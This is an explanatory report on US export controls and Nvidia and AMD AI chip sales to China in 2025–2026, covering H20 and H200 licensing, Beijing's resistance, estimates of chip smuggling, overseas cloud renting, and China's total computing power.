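Nvidia was more cautious than the outside forecasters. In August, Kress told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased, but the official forecast included none of it (Nvidia, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Nvidia ended up shipping at most $50 million, or 2.5% of the low end of that range.

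Nvidia had H20s in stock after the April ban, and Kress said it could produce more if orders came in, so supply was not the obstacle. Washington had granted licences only for selected customers, but a shortage of licences doesn't explain the low sales either. In September, Kress said Nvidia had licences for several of its most important Chinese customers but still had "a little geopolitical situation" to work through, PC Gamer reported. Large orders had still not arrived by November, which Kress blamed on "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

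Those two causes are hard to separate, because a company that officials have warned against buying from Nvidia will also consider Huawei more seriously. AMD offers a rough comparison. Its MI308 was also an American chip weakened for the Chinese market, fell under the same 15% deal, and faced the same local competitors. Yet AMD sold more than six times as much in a single quarter as Nvidia did in the whole period. AMD's orders dated from earlier in 2025, and it shipped the chips once it had a licence (Sun, 2026). Nvidia also had $2.5 billion of H20s that it had been unable to ship in April, but it recovered very little of that business.

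Some Chinese companies still wanted older American chips in late 2025, and the Chinese authorities let at least some of those chips in. The contrast between AMD and Nvidia suggests that pressure aimed at Nvidia hurt H20 sales more than competition did. This is only one comparison, though, and AMD's success did not last. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast just $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the following quarter and would not predict any after that.

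### Why did Beijing discourage the purchases?

Offence at American officials may have affected the timing of the campaign. On 15 July Lutnick told CNBC that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August, again from unnamed sources, that some senior Chinese leaders found these remarks insulting and that regulators then looked for ways to discourage purchases. The summons came 16 days after the interview. But irritation is a poor explanation for a campaign that was still spreading to new chips and new kinds of buyer in November, and the antitrust investigation had begun in 2024, before Lutnick took office.

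The security worry had more substance. A Chinese bank or ministry cannot easily check what an American chip does, and US politicians were openly discussing chips that would report their location. The worry also fits reports that officials pressed hardest on companies with government ties. It explains less well why the regulator gave no public warning when Chinese firms bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s early in 2025, or why AMD's chips, which any American tracking law would also have covered, still reached customers at the end of the year. Regulators may have believed in the danger and also used it as a public reason to discourage purchases they opposed on other grounds.

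China also had a reason to hold out for a better chip. On 11 August Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of its newer Blackwell chip for a cut of 30% to 50%, and later that month Huang called Blackwell sales to China "a real possibility". Buyers who believed them might well have waited, and the Chinese government was in a better position to ask for more if it didn't seem eager for the H20. Trump approved the faster H200 in December, but Beijing restricted purchases of that chip too, which is hard to explain if it had turned down the H20 mainly to get a better one.

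In the trade talks, Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to the Financial Times. Access to it would have helped Huawei and other Chinese companies make better chips of their own, which suggests that Beijing had priorities other than buying H20s.

Support for Chinese chip designers is the motive that best fits the whole campaign. It explains why regulators targeted first the H20, then the RTX Pro 6000D, which was not sold under a US licence, and then all foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. The Financial Times reported that regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers how their products compared with the Nvidia chips available in China, and had concluded that the best domestic ones were as good or better. Such support also continued an old policy, since China had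 adopted a national plan for its semiconductor industry in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Investors seemed to expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit. The day after Nvidia's August results, Cambricon's shares rose almost 16% and became the most expensive in China, Gordon reports. A week earlier, the AI company DeepSeek had released a model with a feature designed for Chinese-made chips.

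Chinese firms had bought many H20s before April 2025 and evidently found them useful, but regulators were asking them to give up computing power in the short term to guarantee domestic suppliers a market. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and said its absence had helped competitors build up customers and developers. Nvidia was campaigning against US export controls and had good reason to stress that harm, but by then it needed approval from both governments to sell a competitive AI chip in China.

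## On what terms was the H200 approved, and how many chips reached China?

The United States agreed to license H200 sales to China if the chips first passed through America, where an independent laboratory would test them and customs would charge a 25% tariff. Nvidia also had to stay within a quantity limit and vouch for its customers. By May 2026 Washington had approved exports of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Probably fewer than 100,000 H200s had reached the mainland under licence by the time Nvidia stopped shipping in November, mainly because Beijing ran its own approval system and let in very few.

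### The December announcement

President Trump announced the approval of H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Unlike the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down for China, the H200 was also sold to American customers.

Trump said the new policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He also promised conditions "that allow for continued strong National Security". A month later, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what that meant. The administration's main reassurance was that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, but the H200 was only one generation behind Blackwell, then Nvidia's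 main product line.

### What the January rule required

Under the January 2026 rule, an application got case-by-case review only if it met a list of conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

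The performance ceiling is about a third above the H200 in both total processing performance and memory bandwidth, high enough to include AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives as an example. But Nvidia could not design a new chip for China just under the ceiling, as it had with the H20, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

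The volume limit ties sales in China to sales at home. For each model of chip,

total processing performance exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of total processing performance shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

Since both sides of the comparison use the same chip, this amounts to one chip for China for every two in America. The count starts with the model's first commercial shipment to US customers, so Nvidia began with a large allowance from its past H200 sales. The Center for a New American Security estimated that the limit would permit about 900,000 H200s. That allowance would grow slowly as American customers moved on to newer chips. But each model has its own allowance, so the H200 limit does not cap China's total chip imports. For example, the H100 also falls under the performance ceiling, and Nvidia could apply to sell it separately.

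An exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes both the H200 and the Blackwell chips, so a new Chinese order could well compete with an American one. The condition is easiest to meet with chips that have already been made. In August 2026 Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

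Before any shipment leaves the United States, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample of the chips. It checks that their speed, memory and connections do not exceed what the exporter declared. BIS said in its press release that the tests verify "performance and security", but the rule lists only technical specifications, and the laboratory does not check who will use the chips.

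The exporter must confirm that no military, military-intelligence or weapons programme will use the chips, directly or remotely. It must also send BIS the buyer's own account of how it screens its customers, a description of the buyer's physical security, and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s.

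Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. BIS can have chips counted and tested in the United States. It relies mostly on information that originates with the buyer to learn how a data centre in China uses them, although it reserves the right to check by "any methods it deems appropriate".

The new policy also applied only to buyers located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted H200s for data centres elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, and for transfers of the chips within China after delivery.

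### Why the 25% became a tariff

The H200 is made in Taiwan, so shipping it to China through the United States means crossing the Pacific twice. But only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), exports from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The laboratory test must also take place on US customs territory. When the chips enter the United States, customs can charge the 25% tariff that Washington introduced alongside the rule.

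This detour avoided the main legal objections to the 15% charge on the H20. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, and Congress has given presidents the power to set some import taxes. Customs also already had a system for collecting tariffs, while there had been none for collecting the 15% charge.

The new arrangement lost the old one's best constitutional defence, because an H200 that has passed through an American laboratory is clearly exported from a US state. A challenger could argue that a tariff on goods that enter the country only to be re-exported is an export tax under another name. That argument would be stronger if the tariff spared chips that stayed in the United States. But Nvidia was unlikely to sue, because it had agreed to the charge.

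Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026. If customs charged the tariff on the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million from those sales.

### Licences without deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other companies were among the latest to win approval for advanced Nvidia or AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story.

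The quantities stayed confidential until 19 November, when Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the 2018 export control law to publish the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

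That total is close to the 900,000 H200s that the Center for a New American Security thought the volume limit would allow. But it includes AMD's chips, so BIS had not necessarily used up Nvidia's allowance. The total also does not measure deliveries. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

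All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, as Mast's committee highlighted. This seems at odds with a rule that bars military users, but the rule uses BIS's own definition of a military end user, and BIS evidently decided that these buyers did not meet it.

On the same day, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people. Two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources are anonymous, but the allegation is specific and comes from several people.

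If the report is right, it casts doubt on the case-by-case review, which protects national security only if officials can refuse a licence. The customer checks in particular call for judgement. The report matters less for the number of chips that reached China. By May, Washington had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody had shipped, and more licences would have made little difference while Beijing kept the chips out.

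### Beijing's own licences

China was resisting the H200 before BIS published its rule. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had said the country was "rejecting" the chip. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that had helped to discourage H20 orders in 2025. A Chinese company therefore needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to import the chips.

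Beijing loosened its position slightly in July 2026. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, The Information reported. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. This fits the policy of building a market for domestic chipmakers, because the exception was for training, and Huawei's chips are weakest in large training clusters.

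Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few" H200 chips had shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first sizeable deliveries came soon afterwards. On 19 August, Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites a source who said several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each by early November. Other small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

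These were small fractions of what Washington had approved. The Financial Times put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips. According to the House records, that is roughly right for Alibaba but too low for Tencent. Beijing wanted most of each allowance to stay outside the mainland (also reported in James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and regulators steered buyers towards Hong Kong.

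This makes some sense, because engineers in Beijing can run a training job on chips in another city. A company could use its H200s in Hong Kong while the data centres on the mainland filled up with Chinese processors. But Tom's Hardware thinks Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts before counting cooling or other equipment.

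Two people told Reuters that the same number of H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. If they were right, the plan to use the chips in Hong Kong had made little progress.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened to the chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | About 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved by BIS; no H200s delivered | House records; press reports |
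| 14 July | "Very few" H200s shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | Kessler's testimony |
| 19 August | About 10,000 each delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | Two unnamed sources |
| 25 October | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China since late July | Nvidia |
| 6 November | About 10,000 each delivered to several firms; about 600,000 in Hong Kong | One unnamed source; two unnamed sources |

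### Do the figures fit together?

The $2.4 billion is the most reliable figure, second only to the licensing records, because Nvidia reported it to investors. Dividing it by the price of an H200 gives a rough count of the chips sold, but the available prices vary widely.

A Chinese university's purchase on 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (about $67,000 at roughly 6.5 yuan to the dollar), according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Reuters heard of a server with eight H200s on offer at the end of October for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price of a year earlier. Dividing the server price by eight gives roughly $115,000 per chip, compared with $38,000 a year earlier.

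These prices all include a dealer's margin, and the server prices also cover other parts, so Nvidia probably received less per chip. A 2025 estimate implied that the H20 sold for about $15,000. That is a rough minimum for the H200, because Nvidia would be unlikely to charge less for a chip that is more than six times as fast.

| Price per H200 | Basis | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
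| $15,000 | Estimated price of an H20 in 2025 | 160,000 |
| $38,000 | One eighth of a server in China, October 2025 | 62,000 |
| $67,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 36,000 |
| $115,000 | One eighth of a server offered in China, October 2026 | 21,000 |

The middle two rows match the reported deliveries quite well. If four to six companies each received about 10,000 chips, the total would be 40,000 to 60,000, and Nvidia would have received $40,000 to $60,000 per chip. The lower end is more plausible, since large customers buying directly from Nvidia would not normally pay as much per chip as a university buying two cards. Nvidia reported the revenue as "Hopper data centre products", which may include more than H200s, and some of the chips that arrived during the summer may belong to the previous quarter. Still, there is no sign of large unreported shipments of licensed chips, since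 even at the price of an H20, the revenue covers less than a fifth of the chips that BIS had approved by May.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had covered all of them, each would have cost $4,000, about a quarter of the price of an H20. Nvidia therefore cannot have recorded most of them as sales to China.

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had not yet sold them. The Financial Times had reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s, and the two reports may describe largely the same chips. But Kessler had said in July that the number shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong together was trivial, so nearly all of the 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong in the following 16 weeks. If they took the route that BIS required, they also went through the United States first and incurred the tariff. Even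 at $15,000 a chip, the tariff would have come to $2.25 billion, a large sum to pay on goods that Beijing was refusing to admit.

Nvidia might instead have sold the chips to distributors or server makers elsewhere and recorded the revenue outside China. Or the chips might have gone to Hong Kong straight from Asia, though BIS presumes denial for exports by that route. Reuters's two sources may also have been wrong about the number or the location. The House records stop in May, so they don't show which explanation is right. The revenue and the reported deliveries are better evidence of what China received until someone accounts for the stockpile, and they suggest that between 35,000 and 80,000 licensed H200s are on the mainland.

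### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Kress said that shipments had stopped. The omission from the forecast alone would be weak evidence of that, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the following quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

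Weak demand is an unlikely cause. Server prices had tripled in a year, and Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. Those orders totaled more than $35 billion at sticker price, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter.

Beijing's restrictions explain why H200 sales could not grow much, but they don't fully explain why Nvidia would give up the sales that China did allow. Events in Washington may have mattered more. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Huang resigned the week before the halt amid allegations about his personal conduct, and that the halt came a day after the government issued new export rules. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export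 controls on the same day as the halt. The company could also afford to stop, since licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter. This evidence is circumstantial, and Nvidia may simply have run out of orders that Beijing would approve.

Congress had opposed the sales almost from the start. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). On 1 December, after the halt, House committees questioned Huang under oath. They then released a 253-page record of the interview and called for an export-control law by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

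Huang still defended licensed sales that week, arguing that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). His objection is weaker because Beijing was already protecting Huawei's market by keeping out chips that Washington was willing to sell. The lawmakers were also interested in unlicensed chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company had not known.

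## How much US computing power did Chinese firms get through overseas data centres and smuggling?

Smuggling probably brought much more US computing power into China than licensed sales did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is at least eight times the number of licensed H200s that seem to have reached the mainland by November 2026. Chinese firms also rented US chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. The cloud companies don't publish how many chips they rented out to these firms.

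### Why renting was legal

US export law controls shipments of goods and transfers of software and technology. If a Malaysian company runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a customer in Beijing can send it data and receive the results without any chip crossing a border. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied this way, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

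A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance needed a licence to take delivery of an H100, but could rent the same chip from a Singaporean owner without one. BIS restated the licence requirement in May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that it is unclear how many chips such subsidiaries received in the year before the restatement, and that the new guidance did not require data centres to stop using them.

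### How much did Chinese firms rent?

The available estimate of how much US computing power Chinese firms rent gives only wide bounds. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the 16 million that major US cloud companies own, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and allows for what US AI laboratories rent. The upper figure is a limit on what Chinese firms could have rented, and is little guide to what they did rent.

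The limit for data centres outside the United States is lower. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The other 18%, spread across all other countries, would be roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Customers in Europe, Japan and the Gulf use much of that, so Chinese firms probably rented far less than 3.6 million outside the United States.

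Press reports show that leading Chinese firms commonly used overseas data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in foreign-owned data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. The newspaper's sources described a steady move offshore after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. In August 2026, Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* found that Chinese cloud companies were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers had also begun negotiating to rent systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that use Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell.

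Chinese developers could also get Blackwell chips. Most of the chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, allegedly cannot account for were Blackwells, and in 2025 the Financial Times found that the Blackwell B200 was the most widely available chip on China's black market. It is therefore plausible that some leading Chinese models were trained on Blackwells, although this evidence does not link any particular model to any particular chips.

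ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "know your customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to identify who rents from them. Without something similar, outsiders will struggle to narrow the range of estimates.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Analysts have more evidence about smuggling, because prosecutors and journalists have described individual cases. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI produced a new one in April 2026. The table gives all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

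| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the figure above | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch used part of their method.

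That method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000, close to the published estimate. The range for sales per dealer is very wide because it is based on what a few dealers told reporters.

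Epoch made a second estimate from the other end of the trade. It listed public allegations about diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for claims that may be false and raised it for smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version shows which assumption matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the chips in the largest case reached China, half of those in the second largest, and all of the rest. Suppose also that 80% of this reporting is accurate and that outsiders detect a quarter of all smuggling. The total is then

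(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

With a detection rate of 10%, the estimate is 1.5 million, and with 80% it is 190,000. Epoch's full simulation gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. Epoch based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling much. It also gives the upper limit for the detection rate as 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

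The dealer method gave a median of about 700,000, and Epoch combined the two to reach 660,000.

Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to the *Geopolitics of AI* page. Trading partners' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, but this gap of $3.2 billion is large. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, that much money would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If one route carried that many, a total of several hundred thousand would be believable.

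Epoch says that demand for black-market chips appeared to fall at first when Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again. Beijing then discouraged H20 purchases, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered. This suggests that legal supply can replace some smuggling, but only if China lets the chips in.

### The prosecutions

The largest case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several of them and arrested an executive, accusing them of diverting servers containing $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 and, more generally, that most of the servers the defendants ordered went there. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Epoch counts the case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of the total on its list.

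A plea deal involving the company Hao Global provides firmer evidence, though on a much smaller scale. It covers 1,776 H100s and H100-class chips believed to have reached China.

Singapore prosecutors brought a fraud case over servers that suppliers had sent on to Malaysia. According to Fortune (2025), the minister K. Shanmugam said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The case might therefore end in fraud convictions even if no one establishes that the chips went to China.

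### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors. 7Road split it off in Singapore in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By October 2025, US and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese firms get round the export controls, as the OECD's *US and Singapore Investigate Megaspeed* (2025) records.

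The central evidence concerns Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion between its founding and November 2025, according to a press investigation that Epoch cites. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China, they added some 111,000 H100-equivalents to its stock. They might also have been in storage, in transit or waiting for installation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Without Megaspeed, the simplified calculation above gives about 430,000 H100-equivalents.

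The question was still unresolved when the inventory became public. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that there was no clear evidence of violations so far, and the US government had not put the company on a trade blacklist. Singapore's police had questioned the founder, who was no longer in custody and was helping investigators.

The case became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). He had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom news reports described as a suspected Chinese agent. AP said in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that it could not independently confirm those reports, and quoted Megaspeed as saying it takes its duty to comply with US export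 law "extremely seriously". The affair gave Congress a reason to ask what Nvidia knew about its customer, but it is not evidence of where the chips went.

### Would the diffusion rule have made a difference?

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand fell into the diffusion rule's middle tier, so ordinary licences would have allowed each country about 50,000 H100s over three years. Megaspeed's missing chips alone equal more than twice that. Ordinary licences would not have allowed a Malaysian data-centre boom on this scale.

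The rule might still have come too late to stop Megaspeed. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and Crypto News Navigator reports that the company completed most of its purchases within six weeks that spring. If strictly enforced, the rule would have affected later orders.

Trusted operators could also have built far more than the ordinary cap allowed. An American company with universal status could have kept up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country. A company with 3 million H100-equivalents, roughly the average for the five largest owners, could have kept 210,000 of them in Malaysia alone. Strict security terms would have made smuggling by these operators less likely, but they could still have rented chips to Chinese customers for many purposes. The rule's restriction on training exempted open-weight models, and Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many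 of their best models.

The diffusion rule would therefore probably have done more against smuggling through small regional companies than against renting.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule aimed directly at the renting of chips in overseas data centres. Commerce said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

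*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), leaves the 2009 opinion partly intact because it does not treat renting computing power as an export. Instead, it controls shipments of chips according to how the data centre will use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

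"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in aggregate. In chips, that is

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s.

This is a low threshold. A cluster of 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that 50,000 H100s can perform in two months. The rule therefore also covers customers who rent chips for research or to run finished models, and who use far less computing power than training a leading model requires.

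Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing work, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among them. If a data centre starts serving Chinese firms above the threshold after receiving its chips, the party making the change needs a licence at that point.

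Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt, so ByteDance could keep renting chips to pick videos for TikTok. But the same chips can train a language model, so BIS will depend on operators to know what their customers are running.

A possibly larger gap is that the rule appears to leave Chinese firms free to rent computing power in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. BIS describes its target as computing power in foreign data centres, and an operator that buys chips for a data centre in Ohio does not export them.

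The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil targets smuggling, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in those countries. US-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports, which favours American cloud companies over local ones such as Megaspeed. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip supply.

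The rule's text makes it effective on publication, which was 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said that it would take effect in 90 days, but that period is for data centres that already served Chinese firms above the threshold. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A separate 30-day provision covers some shipments already on their way, and the public can comment until 19 January.

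The deadline for existing data centres has a weaker legal basis than the rest of the rule. These centres received their chips when BIS's published opinions allowed renting, and the only stated consequence for operators without a licence is that they will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier projects contestable. The threat may still work, because a data centre that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose customers to one that can.

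Singapore's government said it was studying the details of the rule, which Garekar thinks could end the region's data-centre boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). In late October Megaspeed was still building a large data centre at Kota Tinggi in Malaysia. Its suppliers now need a US licence to ship advanced chips there.

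## How much did licensed sales change China's total computing power?

Licensed sales barely changed China's total computing power. The H200s that reached the Chinese mainland by November 2026 added perhaps 2% to 4% to what China had at the end of 2025, an amount of computing power the United States adds about every day or two. The effect could have been much larger, since the chips that Washington had approved for export by May 2026 had roughly as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make that year.

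### How much computing power does each country have?

The research group Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in two ways. One count, *AI Chip Owners*, assigns chips to the companies that own them. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the revenue they report to investors, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H20 equal to 0.15 of an H100 and an H200 equal to one H100.

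At the end of 2025, Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or slightly more than 1 million.

That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would raise it to about 1.7 million, but Epoch also says smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million. The smuggling estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

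Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk came to 2.7 million, but it included computing power rented from Western cloud companies. A colleague added up the workloads that Chinese AI companies run and got 2.8 million, ChinaTalk reports. The two did not compare numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and the colleague concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

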